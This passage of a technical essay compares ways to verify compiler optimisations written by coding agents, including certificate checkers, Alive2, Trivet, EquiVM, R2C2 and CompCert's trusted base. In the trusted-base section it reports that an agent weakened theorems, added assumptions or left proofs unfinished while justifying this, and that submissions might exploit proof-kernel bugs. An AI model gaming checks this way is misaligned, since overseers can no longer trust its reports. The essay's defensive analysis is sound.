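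Solidus has the same weakness as Rinard's verified passes, since its output is almost three times as long as the standard compiler's. The proof guarantees only that any output is correct, so Paradigm relies on tests to show that the compiler accepts the programs it should. The code is at an early stage and nobody has audited it.

### A proof of lazy code motion

Rinard had expected the gap to be larger for lazy code motion, a pass that moves calculations earlier. He has since supervised Claude Code, using Opus 4.8, in writing a full proof of that pass. *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) presents the proof but doesn't report how much work it took, so his prediction remains untested.

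The Nexis compiler has tools that should reduce the work of later proofs. A developer describes an analysis in a short specification, and Nexis generates a worklist program with proofs that the program's results satisfy the specification and are the best possible. In the earlier experiment, the agent needed a separate session to prove this kind of fact about constant propagation.

The Nexis proof covers less than full refinement, however. Consider this program:

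```
original                        transformed
if p { y := a / b }             if p { t := a / b; y := t }
                                else { t := a / b }
while i != n { i := i + 2 }     while i != n { i := i + 2 }
x := a / b                      x := t
```

When `p` is true, the original program performs the division twice and the transformed one performs it once. But if `p` is false, `b` is zero, `i` is even and `n` is odd, the original loops forever without dividing, while the transformed program stops with a division by zero before it reaches the loop. Nexis permits this because its theorem for lazy code motion doesn't cover programs that run forever.

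Axon's checker would reject the change even if the loop always ended, because the division in the `else` branch has no counterpart at that point in the original. To use certificates for lazy code motion, the agent would probably have to extend the checker with a way to show that the original program eventually performs the division.

Unlike Axon's certificates, the Nexis proof also establishes that, on every run that halts, the transformed program calculates each expression no more often than it would under any other safe placement. This rules out a pass that has been made to optimize less so that it is easier to prove correct. Nexis handles only integers, without arrays or floating-point numbers, so the proof does not carry over directly to a language like Axon's.

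### How long the advantage might last

Better provers shorten both routes, because updating a verified checker is also mostly proof work. For a rough estimate from Rinard's figures, suppose that the checker updates were entirely proof work, and that the verified route was too, apart from the 2 hours 33 minutes that the certificate versions took. If agents became ten times faster at proofs alone, the verified route would take 4 hours 41 minutes and the certificate route 2 hours 57 minutes. The verified route would then take 1.6 times as long as the certificate route, down from 3.7, and the saving on all three passes would fall from 17 hours to less than two.

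At that point, it might be worth fully proving simple passes correct to avoid run-time checks and false rejections. A closely related proof to copy, or shared tools like those in Nexis, would help reach that point sooner.

The advantage of checking should last longest for passes that change often. The agent built verified constant propagation in stages, starting with assignments, then adding conditional jumps, comparisons and division. Every stage required extensive changes to the proof. With certificates, similar changes to a pass usually take effect at once. Proofs also lag behind the code while a compiler is under development. Axon spent most of its 34 days with unfinished proofs, and Rinard notes that the optimisations with certificates had much shorter periods without a guarantee.

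He recommends certificates while developers are still designing and tuning an optimisation, and a full proof once it has settled. Instruction scheduling roughly followed this order, from Tristan and Leroy's validators in 2008 to Yang, Shirako and Sarkar's verified list scheduler in 2024. The list scheduler's proof holds for any priorities, so even a fully verified pass can leave the parts that need frequent tuning outside the proof.

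## What if no validator exists for the transformation?

CompCert's validators accept only the kinds of change their designers planned for, and Axon's checker accepts only changes that a certificate can express. A coding agent may write a pass that makes some other kind of change, and building a validator for it may not be worth the effort. A grader can then try a general equivalence checker, which compares two programs without being told which pass produced the second. Alternatively, an AI model can write a new proof for each transformation. The proof kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks proofs, then accepts or rejects each one.

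### Turning refinement into a search

LLVM is a compiler framework used by compilers for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. Its optimisations work on a common intermediate representation, LLVM IR, so one checker can examine any pass that changes functions one at a time. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes such a checker. It generates logical and arithmetic constraints that describe an input on which the optimised function fails to refine the original. An SMT solver then either finds values that satisfy the constraints or establishes that none exist, in which case the optimisation passes.

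The constraints must account for two kinds of undefined behaviour. Dividing by zero is immediately undefined. Other operations can produce a value called poison, as when an addition marked "no signed wrap" overflows. Poison spreads through later arithmetic but causes undefined behaviour only when the program depends on it, for example by branching on it. This lets a compiler move an addition that might overflow out of a loop.

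For each register, Alive2 keeps one expression for the value and another for whether the value is poison. Where two branches meet, it combines their expressions into an if-then-else. It also tracks whether the function has done anything immediately undefined. For an input x, write U(x) for "the function's behaviour is immediately undefined", P(x) for "it returns poison" and v(x) for the value it returns. Use subscript 1 for the original function and 2 for the optimised one. For a simple function without loops or memory, the solver looks for an x such that

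¬U₁(x) ∧ [U₂(x) ∨ (¬P₁(x) ∧ (P₂(x) ∨ v₁(x) ≠ v₂(x)))].

Suppose a function returns `x + 1 > x` for a signed 32-bit integer, and a pass replaces the comparison with `true`. The comparison is false only when `x` is 2,147,483,647, because adding 1 then wraps to a negative number. If the addition is marked "no signed wrap", the original returns poison for that input and the optimised function may return anything, so the solver finds no counterexample. Without the mark, the original returns `false`, and the solver reports 2,147,483,647 as a counterexample.

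Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests and reported 47 new bugs, of which LLVM's developers had fixed 28 by publication. Some of the bugs came from disagreements about the language. LLVM's manual was vague about how the `select` instruction, which picks one of two values, handles poison. There were at least five possible answers, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. The researchers had to persuade LLVM's developers to settle on one before anybody could say which passes were wrong. In *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues extended the method to optimisations of memory accesses and found 21 new bugs.

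### Where the solver stops

Alive2's developers wanted no false alarms, because LLVM's developers would ignore a tool that often reported bugs in correct code. To keep the solver's task manageable, they accepted that it would miss some bugs. Alive2 unrolls each loop only a fixed number of times, so if the limit is four iterations, it accepts a pass whose mistake first appears in the fifth. A verified validator instead rejects some correct code so that it never accepts wrong code. A grader can treat a counterexample from Alive2 as strong evidence of a bug, but for code with loops, its acceptance is closer to passing a very thorough test than to a proof.

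Alive2 also checks one integer width at a time. A rule it has verified for 32-bit integers might fail for 8-bit ones, and a rule that involves two widths needs a separate check for every combination.

Finally, the solver may run out of time. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to bit-blasting, in which the solver replaces integer arithmetic with circuits that operate on single bits. Multiplication and division produce large circuits that hide simple algebraic facts. For example, dividing one unsigned integer by another and multiplying the result by the divisor never gives more than the original number. Alive2 could not confirm this for 32-bit integers in two hours. Waiting longer rarely helps. Alive2's developers got less than 5% more results when they raised the time limit from one minute to five.

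### From C to machine code in the seL4 kernel

A general checker can also cover a whole compiler at once. Researchers had proved the C code of the seL4 operating system kernel correct, but their proof didn't show that gcc preserved the code's meaning. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, therefore checked the machine code that unmodified gcc produced from the kernel's 9,500 lines of C.

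The tool first translates the machine code into logical formulas and proves that the translation is accurate. It turns these formulas and the C code into graphs of the same form, then uses SMT solvers to prove that the machine code for each function refines the C code. Heuristics find corresponding points in each pair of loops, so the proof can cover any number of iterations.

*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) recounts that the tool took about an hour to validate every function except three with nested loops at gcc's first optimisation level. At the second level, it validated 145 of 225 functions. Validation also required manual edits to the kernel's source, including rewriting two functions. It did not cover the kernel's assembly routines or some of the code that controls hardware.

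Dynamo, a later tool for x86 processors, shows a similar decline. On the compression program bzip2, it validated 64 of 72 functions at the first optimisation level and 54 at the second. A general checker doesn't need a record of the compiler's optimisations, but it must still establish how the two programs correspond, and aggressive optimisation makes that harder. Its verdict also depends on the solvers. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes an attempt to repeat the seL4 result with more dependable tools.

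### A new proof for each transformation

Liao and colleagues built Trivet to handle LLVM transformations that are difficult for a solver. It uses a language model to find a proof in Lean and accepts only what Lean's kernel has checked. The rule about division works as an example, with unsigned integers of width w:

```
before                     after
q := x / y                 return true
return q * y <= x
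```

Trivet first generates a theorem from the two functions that the new function refines the old one, either for a particular width or for every permitted width. The language model has no part in this step and may not change the theorem later.

Next, Trivet writes most of the proof itself. It goes through the operations that can cause undefined behaviour or poison and divides the proof into cases:

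| Case | Original function | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| `y` is zero or poison | Undefined behaviour | Nothing, since any result is allowed |
| `x` is poison | Returns poison | Nothing, since `true` is an allowed result |
| All other inputs | Returns a value | `q * y <= x` is true |

Trivet completes the first two cases automatically and leaves the third to GPT-5.5, a language model running in the coding agent Codex. A short argument is enough. If r is the remainder of the division, then x = q · y + r and r is not negative, so q · y is at most x. Since x fits in w bits, so does q · y, and the multiplication can't wrap around. When Lean finds a mistake, the model gets the error message and tries again. Trivet took 339 seconds to prove the 32-bit version that Alive2 couldn't prove.

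Other transformations leave more for the model to prove. For example, if the new function contains an addition marked as non-wrapping, the model must also prove that the addition never overflows on the remaining inputs.

Meanwhile, Trivet asks the model for a counterexample with specific widths and inputs. It evaluates both functions on these values inside Lean and turns any failure of refinement into a proof that the theorem is false. Because the model can choose the widths, the numbers can be tiny. One incorrect rule fails for integers of two and three bits because the new code shifts a two-bit number by two places, which produces poison. The model gets five attempts, and Trivet stops as soon as it has proved or disproved the theorem.

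Trivet can also handle an optimisation that replaces a simple loop with code that has no loop. Suppose a loop repeatedly subtracts `b` from `x` and counts the subtractions in `q`, and a pass replaces it with a division. Trivet's model has to work out an invariant from the code, in this case that `q` plus the rounded-down value of `x / b` stays the same. It then proves that each iteration preserves the invariant. In Axon, the optimiser would supply such an invariant in its certificate.

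Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 transformations based on real LLVM cases, half of them valid, with a limit of two hours each:

| Transformations | Trivet | Alive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, fixed width, easy for a solver | 15 of 15, median 463 s | 15 of 15, under 1 s each |
| Valid, fixed width, hard for a solver | 15 of 15, median 492 s | 5 of 15, median 941 s |
| Valid, any width | 30 of 30, median 614 s | Not supported |
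| Invalid, fixed width | 30 of 30, median 46 s | 29 of 30, median 0.1 s |
| Invalid, any width | 30 of 30, median 56 s | Not supported |
| Valid, with a loop | 14 of 14, median about 25–29 min | Not run |
| Invalid, with a loop | 13 of 14, median about 1.5–3.5 min | Not run |

Trivet therefore decided 147 cases and proved all 74 valid ones. Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 valid fixed-width cases without loops, but its success rate on ordinary LLVM code may differ, because the researchers included 15 of the 30 for having operations that are difficult for solvers. On the other 15, which were easier, Alive2 was hundreds of times faster than Trivet.

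In the one undecided case, the transformation replaced a loop that adds `x` to a total `n` times with the product `x * n`. The arithmetic is correct, but if `n` is zero and `x` is poison, the loop never uses `x` and returns zero, while the multiplication returns poison. The model did not find this difference in five attempts.

For transformations without loops, a proof cost $1.47 on average and a refutation $0.08. These averages cover only the cases that the model could also solve without Trivet's partly written proofs, so the average for all cases is probably higher. Without that help, the same proofs cost $13.23 on average, and the model failed on 13 of the 60 valid cases.

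Trivet covers only integer instructions, not memory accesses or floating-point numbers, so it could not check, for instance, a pass that swaps nested loops over an array.

### Proofs about whole programs

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou apply the same idea to complete smart contracts. Their system, EquiVM, works on bytecode for the Ethereum blockchain. An agent writes a specification in Stele, a high-level language similar to the contract language Solidity, and tests it against the bytecode on random inputs. Scripts then generate the theorem and an outline of the proof, and the agent completes the proof in Lean. The theorem is that, for every possible call to the contract from every possible state, the bytecode either runs out of gas, the fee that pays for computation, or gives the same result as the specification.

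Agents have proved 35 contracts this way, including the main contracts of several large financial services. The researchers kept detailed records for nine of them. The agent, using GPT-6 Astra, worked for 6 to 35 hours on each proof and needed one to six prompts from a person. The finished proofs are 20,000 to 200,000 lines long, and Lean takes 4 to 46 minutes to check each one. Four of the nine theorems have extra conditions, some of which exclude only impossible situations, such as a call with more gas than any block can supply.

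The researchers used two flat-rate subscriptions at $200 a month each and finished the evaluation within a month, so there is no meaningful price per proof. One of the longer proofs, for a Uniswap currency exchange contract, used about 677 million tokens, nearly all of them cached input.

EquiVM relates the bytecode to a specification rather than to the source code, so somebody still has to read the specification. The agent adjusts the specification until it agrees with the bytecode, so it could copy a compiler mistake into the specification. In two contracts, however, the agent noticed a known compiler bug in the bytecode, and the researchers switched to a compiler version that had fixed it.

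A new version of a contract needs a new proof, but the agent can reuse much of the old one. The first proof for Safe, a digital wallet, took about 18 hours. After each of four changes to the source, the agent repaired the proof in less than two hours. After a change to an optimiser setting, the repair took 28 minutes, mostly because instructions had moved. After a switch to the compiler's other code generator, the repair took 11 hours and 14 prompts, because the new generator reorganised most of the code.

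Developers want to convert old C programs to Rust because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that are common in C. Language models can do the conversion, but a model may restructure a program in any way, which makes it difficult to design a validator in advance. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, a system that compiles both programs to LLVM IR and asks an agent to prove in Rocq that the Rust version refines the C version.

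C and Rust can store the same data differently. A C array might become a Rust `Vec`, which also records its length and capacity. R2C2 describes both as a list, so proving that both programs sort the same list doesn't require comparing their memory byte by byte. The steps shared by every translation have general proofs, so the agent only has to prove the step specific to each program.

On 519 C programs averaging 13 lines, R2C2 proved 486 translations correct and reported counterexamples for 26. The other 7 used features it does not support. Only three of the counterexamples were real. In one of the incorrect translations, the C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit integer, so it treats a string of 2³² + 3 characters as if it had three. The Rust version reads the whole string and crashes. Few test suites would catch this error, because triggering it requires a four-gigabyte string.

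The other 23 counterexamples were false alarms, 20 of them involving signed integer overflow. Signed overflow is undefined in C, so the Rust version may do anything when it happens. But the C compiler had already turned the overflowing addition into one that wraps around, which is well defined in LLVM IR. R2C2 compares the compiled programs, so it required the Rust version to wrap around too.

The average check took 23 minutes and cost $2.91, but half cost $1.09 or less. The most expensive, for a program with three nested loops, cost $44.31. On seven difficult programs, GPT-6.1 Sol cost less than GPT-6.1 Terra despite its higher price per token. Sol averaged $27.29 per program, while Terra averaged $40.77 and failed once. Larger programs take much longer. R2C2 also validated both halves of a 312-line image compression library, but the two proofs took 12.6 and 7.0 hours.

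### When does a validator pay for itself?

A validator costs a lot to build but almost nothing to run, while an AI-written proof needs little preparation once the system exists but costs money and time on every run. If a validator costs V to build and c per check, and a new proof costs p, the two break even after

n = V / (p − c)

checks. The following figures are illustrative, and two of them are guesses:

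| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New proof for one function | $1.47 and 11.4 minutes | Trivet's averages for valid transformations without loops |
| One run of the validator | $0 | It takes a small amount of computer time |
| Validator built by an expert | $100,000 | Half a person-year, based on Tristan and Leroy's two validators in one person-year, at a guessed $200,000 a year |
| Validator built by a coding agent | $10,000 | A guess that includes supervision |

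The expert's validator breaks even after about 68,000 checks and the agent's after about 6,800. Suppose a grader runs a new pass on 1,000 programs and the pass changes 20 functions in each. Proving all 20,000 changes separately would cost $29,400, which is more than the agent's validator costs but much less than the expert's, and would take 3,800 hours if the proofs ran one after another. If the pass's author revises it four times and the grader repeats the whole test each time, the total rises to 100,000 proofs and $147,000, which is more than either validator costs.

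Cheaper AI does not necessarily make new proofs a better choice. If the prices of proofs and of agent-built validators both fell by 90%, the break-even point between them would stay at 6,800. Only the comparison with the expert's validator would change.

Not every change needs its own proof, although the calculation assumes so. When Trivet proves a rule for all inputs and widths, the proof covers every later use of the rule. At $1.47 each, proofs for a pass with 100 such rules would cost $147. The grader would still have to check that the pass applies exactly those rules, because Trivet verifies the rules, not the code that applies them. One proof may also be enough for a smart contract, because its bytecode cannot change after deployment.

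A grader can also combine the two methods by running a validator first and asking for a new proof only for the changes it rejects. If the validator in the example rejected 2% of the 20,000 changes and all 400 were correct, the extra proofs would cost $588. Wrong changes would normally cost less to settle, since Trivet's refutations cost only a few cents each.

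## What does the grader still have to trust?

A proof can rule out mistakes in a pass or a validator, but it depends on other things being correct, such as the definition of the machine's instructions. An error in any of these can let a wrong result through, so they all belong to the trusted base. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined each part of CompCert's trusted base in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* and collected the mistakes people had found in it. Much of their inventory also applies to a grader who receives passes from a coding agent.

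### Four arrangements

Suppose an agent submits an optimisation for a compiler that already has proofs for its other passes. The grader can test the new pass, run an unverified validator, run a verified one, or require a proof of the pass itself. The table shows what the grader relies on in each case, leaving aside the proofs of the other passes.

| Item | Tested pass | Unverified validator | Verified validator | Fully verified pass |
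|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of the pass | Trusted on all untested inputs | Not trusted | Not trusted | Proved |
| Code of the validator | None | Trusted | Proved | None |
| Semantics of the languages and the machine | Not used, but tests need expected results | Trusted, as rules built into the validator | Trusted | Trusted |
| Proof kernel and axioms | Not used | Not used | Trusted for the grader's one proof | Trusted for every submitted proof |
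| Extraction | Not used | Not used | Trusted for the validator | Trusted for the pass |
| Link to the oracle | None | Trusted | Trusted | None |
| Parser, assembly printer, assembler, linker | Tested along with the pass | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |

Testing leaves the grader with the fewest items to trust, but one of them is the entire pass. However, tests run the finished program, so they can expose mistakes in the printer or the linker that no proof about the pass would reveal.

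With an unverified validator, a wrong result gets through only if the pass makes a mistake and the validator misses it. This is much less likely if the pass and the validator have nothing in common. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a tool chain from Framatome, which builds safety control systems for nuclear power plants. A code generator turns engineers' diagrams into C, and an independent program compares the C with the diagrams. The two programs are not allowed to share source code, because a fault in shared code could make the second program miss an error made by the first.

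A verified validator and a fully verified pass rely on the same definitions and tools, but the validator also needs a reliable link to the oracle, so by this count it requires slightly more trust. A validator is often shorter than the pass it checks, but its length doesn't affect how much trust it requires. Once the proof kernel has accepted a soundness proof for either a validator or a pass, a mistake in its code can't let a wrong result through.

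A verified validator's soundness theorem covers all pairs of programs and doesn't mention any particular pass, so the grader can write, prove and study it before any submission arrives. Submissions then need no proofs, and the grader has to notice a gap in the theorem only once. Such gaps are easy to overlook. For example, Tristan and Leroy's 2008 validators and the Nexis proof of lazy code motion both leave out programs that run forever.

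A grader who demands full proofs can get part of this advantage by fixing the statement of the theorem and letting the agent supply only the pass and the proof. This is worth doing because, when proofs became difficult, Rinard's agent sometimes weakened a theorem, added assumptions to it or left part of the proof unfinished, and explained why this was acceptable. But the grader still has to run the proof kernel on new material from every submission and look for added axioms and disabled checks. With a verified validator, the kernel processes only the grader's own proof, which matters most if a submission might deliberately exploit a bug in the kernel.

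### The definitions behind the theorem

The grader has to trust the formal semantics of the languages a theorem mentions, because an error there changes the theorem's meaning without making its proof fail. If every pass in a compiler has a proof, those languages are only the source language and the final assembly language. Refinement is transitive, so the overall theorem relates the assembly code directly to the source program and doesn't mention the intermediate languages. The grader has to trust the definitions of intermediate languages if it checks a pass in isolation, because the theorem then relates two programs in those languages.

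CompCert's definition of C assumes, for example, that `malloc`, the function that reserves memory, never fails. On a real computer it can fail, and careful programs check for this. In theory, an optimisation could remove the check and still be proved correct. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does this.

The definition also has to match what other people mean by C. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the seL4 kernel, argued against compiling it with CompCert because the proofs about seL4 use a different formalisation of C from CompCert's, and nobody could be certain the two agreed. He considered it safer to validate gcc's output.

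Definitions of machines can be wrong in the same way. Kalray's processors have a speculative load instruction that returns 0 instead of stopping the program if the address is invalid. CompCert-KVX's assembly semantics originally had the same rule, but some addresses that are invalid in CompCert are valid on the processor. For example, an address just past the end of an array is invalid in CompCert, but the processor allows access to a whole page of memory and may return whatever is stored there. A pass that relied on getting 0 would therefore be wrong despite having a proof. The developers corrected the rule so that the result is unspecified.

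Axon has a known inaccuracy too, in how its model rounds fused multiply-adds. Its six axioms and seven undefined constants also concern floating-point numbers. The axioms state that addition is commutative and that the source language's floating-point operations are the same as the processor's.

### The proof assistant

In Coq (now called Rocq), a proof is a piece of code in a small typed language, and the kernel accepts it if it has the right type. The kernel checks the finished proof, so the grader doesn't have to trust the programs that constructed it, whether they are Coq's own proof commands or AI agents.

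The kernel has bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a count of about one critical bug a year. One bug, which involved types with more than 255 constructors, allowed a proof of a false statement. But they think such a bug is very unlikely to mislead CompCert's developers by accident. It would have to allow a wrong optimisation to be proved correct while the code looked innocent, and the optimisation would have to fail so rarely that tests missed it.

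A grader should also look for disabled checks. Coq normally accepts only functions that it can verify will finish. Without this check, someone could define a function that calls itself forever and declare that it returns a proof of a false statement. Coq has an option that turns the check off, which CompCert never uses. Coq's separate proof checker, `coqchk`, can list where a project has used this option.

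Axioms are statements that Coq accepts without proof. CompCert uses three standard ones, including the rule that every statement is either true or false. Logicians have shown that adding all three to Coq does not create a contradiction. Axioms that a project adds for itself are riskier. Suppose a developer means to declare an external constant as a natural number below 10 but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is below 0, so the declaration is contradictory, and anyone can prove anything from it. The developer can guard against this by first proving that a suitable number exists.

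CompCert also uses axioms to name the OCaml functions it calls. These axioms state only that a function with a certain type exists. The official version has no axioms about what the functions do, so no proof depends on, say, the register allocator returning a correct result.

Finally, extraction removes the proofs from the Coq code and prints the rest as OCaml. Some valid Coq programs don't fit OCaml's type system, so the extractor inserts casts that bypass OCaml's type checks. CompCert may be the only major project that relies on the extractor, so it has had much less testing than OCaml. Even so, Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that could have made CompCert produce wrong code.

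### Calling an oracle from proved code

The link to the oracle involves a less obvious assumption. In Coq, as in mathematics, a function always returns the same value for the same argument. An OCaml function need not. This one returns 1 on the first call, 2 on the second, and so on:

```
let count = ref 0
let f () = count := !count + 1; !count
```

If a developer declares `f` in Coq as an external function, Coq accepts a proof that `f () = f ()`, but the two calls return different numbers when the program runs.

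A compiler could make the same mistake with an oracle. Consider a small change to the accept-or-reject design:

```
run_pass(S):
    if validate(S, oracle(S)):
        return oracle(S)
    else:
        return REJECTED
```

In Coq, both calls to the oracle have the same value, so there is a valid proof that `run_pass` returns only correct programs. But when the compiler runs, the second call might return a different program that the validator hasn't checked. The original version avoids this by calling the oracle once and storing the result.

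CompCert treats its register allocator as a mathematical function, but the allocator keeps some global variables between calls, so it might produce different allocations for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé think it unlikely that CompCert calls an oracle twice and goes wrong because the results differ, but they acknowledge that this isn't obviously impossible. Monniaux and Six explain how a proof could hide the problem. Someone writing a proof about two calls with the same argument could rule out different results as absurd, even though the compiled program could reach that case.

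The may-return monad removes the false assumption. A monad is a way of marking, in a program's types, that a computation does more than calculate a value. Here the mark means that repeated calls may give different results. Write oracle(S) ⇝ C for "a call to the oracle on S may return C". The theorem about the pass then becomes

for all programs C, if run_pass(S) ⇝ C, then C refines S.

In the faulty version, the first call may return C₁ and the second C₂, with no guarantee that they are the same. The validator has accepted C₁, but the pass returns C₂, so the proof correctly fails. The version with a single call can still be proved correct.

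Any function that calls a marked function also needs the mark, so using the monad everywhere would mean rewriting much of CompCert and its proofs. CompCert-KVX uses the monad inside its symbolic-execution checker but removes the mark where the rest of the compiler calls the checker. The checker's proof therefore no longer assumes that impure code behaves like a mathematical function, but the proofs about the surrounding code still do.

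That checker also uses the monad for pointer equality, the comparison of memory addresses that makes hash-consing fast. Suppose a program builds the same expression twice and stores the copies at different addresses as `x` and `y`. Comparing the address of `x` with itself gives true, and comparing it with the address of `y` gives false. In Coq, `x` and `y` are the same value, so no function can distinguish them, and pointer equality can't be a function. With the monad, the developers only have to assume that

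if (x == y) ⇝ true, then x = y.

Nothing follows in the proof when pointer equality returns false. This is enough for a validator, because it accepts a transformation only after finding that expressions are equal. If pointer equality misses an equality, the worst outcome is that the validator rejects a correct transformation.

Even this weak assumption fails for circular data. CompCert-SSA, another research version of CompCert, uses a natural number called `fuel` to limit how long certain searches may run. The Coq code leaves the number unspecified, and the OCaml code defines it as its own successor, so it never runs out. Monniaux and Boulmé found no actual problem with this trick on its own. But adding pointer equality for natural numbers could make it unsound, because `fuel` and `fuel - 1` have the same address. The program could then conclude that the two are equal, which Coq can prove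 to be impossible.

Monniaux and Six avoided the monad in their library for sets. They proved it correct with an ordinary equality test, then had the extractor replace the test with pointer equality. This simplifies the proofs but adds to the trusted base a short piece of OCaml code that must ensure the program never stores two copies of the same set. In their optimisation, a duplicate set would only cause extra work or a failed analysis, because the proofs never depend on two sets being different.

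Axon mostly avoids the problem because the agent wrote the oracles in Lean, where ordinary functions cannot keep hidden counters. A Lean proof cannot depend on how these optimisations work, so any proof about code that calls them must hold for every value they might return.

A grader who accepts oracles in any language could run each one as a separate program, save its output to a file, and pass that file to the validator. The validator would then have two fixed inputs, so the oracle wouldn't need to return the same result if run again. The grader would instead have to trust the code that reads the file, and trust the compiler to continue with exactly the program that the validator accepted.

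### Between the proofs and the processor

CompCert's central proof covers compilation from a syntax tree to a data structure that describes assembly instructions. Most of the parser has its own proof, but the step that simplifies the parsed program and works out its types does not. After the proved compilation, unproved OCaml code expands some instructions into several simpler ones and prints the result as text. An assembler and a linker from another project, such as gcc, then turn the text into a program. Monniaux and Six's list of 15 trusted items also includes the code that handles command-line options and file names. A grader would also have to trust the script that runs the validator and records its result.

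The real mistakes are mostly in this part of the compiler. The last row of the table comes from Axon, and the others come from CompCert or its research versions.

| Mistake | Where | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| `sizeof` used the wrong one of two variables with the same name | C front end | An array of 3 bytes instead of 4 |
| `nand` printed as `and` | Assembly printer, CompCert-KVX | Wrong code for expressions like `~(a & b)` |
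| Operands of some fused multiply-adds printed in the wrong order | Assembly printer | Wrong code if a program requests the instruction explicitly |
| Wrong test for overlapping uses of registers in memory copies | Expansion code for four processor families | Wrong code with no error message |
| Incomplete lists of the registers that some instructions overwrite | Specifications for three processor families | Apparently none |
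| Use of the reserved register x18 | Register allocator, with no rule against it in the machine model | Wrong result in a test program |

Most printing mistakes do no harm because the assembler rejects instructions it doesn't recognise. The two in the table produced valid instructions with a different meaning. Both instructions are rare, so the mistakes went unnoticed for a long time. Random test programs eventually exposed the `nand` mistake.

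The mistake in memory copies was more serious because it affected ARM, AArch64, PowerPC and RISC-V. CompCert represents the copying of a whole C structure as one instruction until the end of compilation, when OCaml code replaces it with loads and stores. These need temporary registers, which may already hold the source or destination address. If a load overwrites the destination address, the next store goes to the wrong place. CompCert tested for such overlaps, but the test was wrong. The faulty code compiled, assembled and linked without warning.

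The incomplete register lists can cause errors when someone adds a new pass. A register holds the address to which a function must return. A function that calls other functions has to save this address first, but one that makes no calls can skip this step. CompCert applies this optimisation only on PowerPC, and only in part. On the other processors, some compound instructions used the return-address register for temporary data, although the specification did not list it as overwritten. This did no harm because every function saved the address anyway. According to Monniaux and Boulmé, if someone had added the optimisation for AArch64 or RISC-V, all the proofs would have succeeded, but some functions would have returned to the wrong place. An agent that submits a new, apparently correct optimisation could trigger an old error like this one.

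Axon's x18 mistake also came from a missing rule. Apple's operating system reserves this register on ARM processors, so programs must not use it, but Axon's register allocator did. The machine model describes the processor, where x18 is an ordinary register, so an allocation that uses it can have a valid certificate. Rinard notes that the model has no obvious place for a rule about the operating system. A test program revealed the mistake by giving a different result from its reference version, and the compiler now has an explicit check that excludes x16, x17 and x18. Random tests later exposed more defects in the machine model.

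Similar problems can arise when a program combines code from two compilers. Suppose a function takes a 32-bit number in a 64-bit register and assumes the register's upper half is zero. If code from another compiler calls the function with arbitrary bits there, the result may be wrong. CompCert's theorem does not cover such calls.

Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert, and none that resulted from extraction or from the axioms for calling OCaml code. Most of the bugs they found were in the last steps, which expand and print instructions. They think researchers focus too much on removing axioms and the extractor from the trusted base, when ordinary, systematic tests of every instruction would improve reliability more. A grader can run such tests with any of the four arrangements.

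Developers can also move trusted code into the proved part of a compiler. Berard and Kreckel report that Framatome's generated C code contains long sequences of assignments that copy small structures, and that CompCert compiled these poorly. Changing the unproved OCaml code would have been risky, so they added a proved pass to Chamois that splits each copy into pieces matching single load and store instructions. The remaining trusted translation is much simpler, with one fixed sequence of instructions for each kind of piece. An untrusted oracle also merges neighbouring copies, and a verified checker examines the result. The functions that copy input signals became 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet adopted the changes in its production tools.

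The assembler and linker can also be checked. AbsInt sells Valex, which compares the finished program with CompCert's internal assembly code, and CompCertELF extends CompCert with a verified x86 assembler. Valex itself appears to be unverified, so a grader that uses it has to trust Valex to detect assembler and linker mistakes, rather than trusting the assembler and linker directly.

### Is the trusted part small?

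A checker can be larger than the program it checks. CertiBlock is an optimiser for Scratch, a language in which children build games from graphical blocks. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (Si and Zhang, 2026) reports that CertiBlock's trusted checker has 9,921 lines, while the optimiser has 3,060. The optimiser proposes changes such as deleting a move that a second move overrides before the screen is redrawn, and the checker has to confirm that the player won't see a difference.

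The checker is so long partly because CertiBlock's certificates contain little useful information. Each one identifies the two versions of the program and names the type of change, its location and what counts as visible behaviour. The checker has to work out why the change is harmless, whereas Axon's optimisations supply the necessary facts. This reasoning differs for each of the six types of change that CertiBlock supports. The code for it takes up 6,060 lines, and each new type adds more.

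All 9,921 lines of CertiBlock's checker are in the trusted base because it is a Python program without a proof. Si and Zhang proved theorems in Lean about a model of Scratch and about versions of two of the checker's central procedures, but nothing formally connects these to the Python code. CertiBlock therefore belongs in the table's second column. Axon's trusted base, by contrast, excludes its checker, which is roughly 1,000 lines long.

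The checker passed all 274 of its tests for individual types of change, but an independent audit found eight cases in which it accepted a change that affected what the player saw. In one, the optimiser removed an unused costume, a picture that a character can wear. The character still looked the same, but the costumes after the deleted one were renumbered, which changed the costume number that another character was displaying on the screen. Si and Zhang fixed all eight mistakes. The checker then accepted none of 4,278 deliberately altered changes, though these mainly tested whether it notices an extra edit.

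The checker's size also depends on which types of change it supports. One type removes a write to a variable if the program overwrites the value before using it. This is the only type that needs a separate component, which is 2,005 lines long and makes up about a fifth of the checker. This type of change removed nothing in 300 real Scratch projects, so dropping support for it would have taken that component out of the trusted base without losing any optimisations on those projects.

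For Axon, a person would have to read the two language definitions, the parser and the assembly printer. This trusted base is about 1,930 lines, not counting the theorem statements and the definitions they use. The nine optimisations are shorter, at about 1,350 lines, but the grader would have to understand how each one works on every possible program and read it again after every revision. The definitions, parser and printer stay the same when an optimisation changes. Even a short trusted base may not have been studied closely. Rinard looked through these parts of Axon and found them broadly plausible, but did not audit them rigorously.

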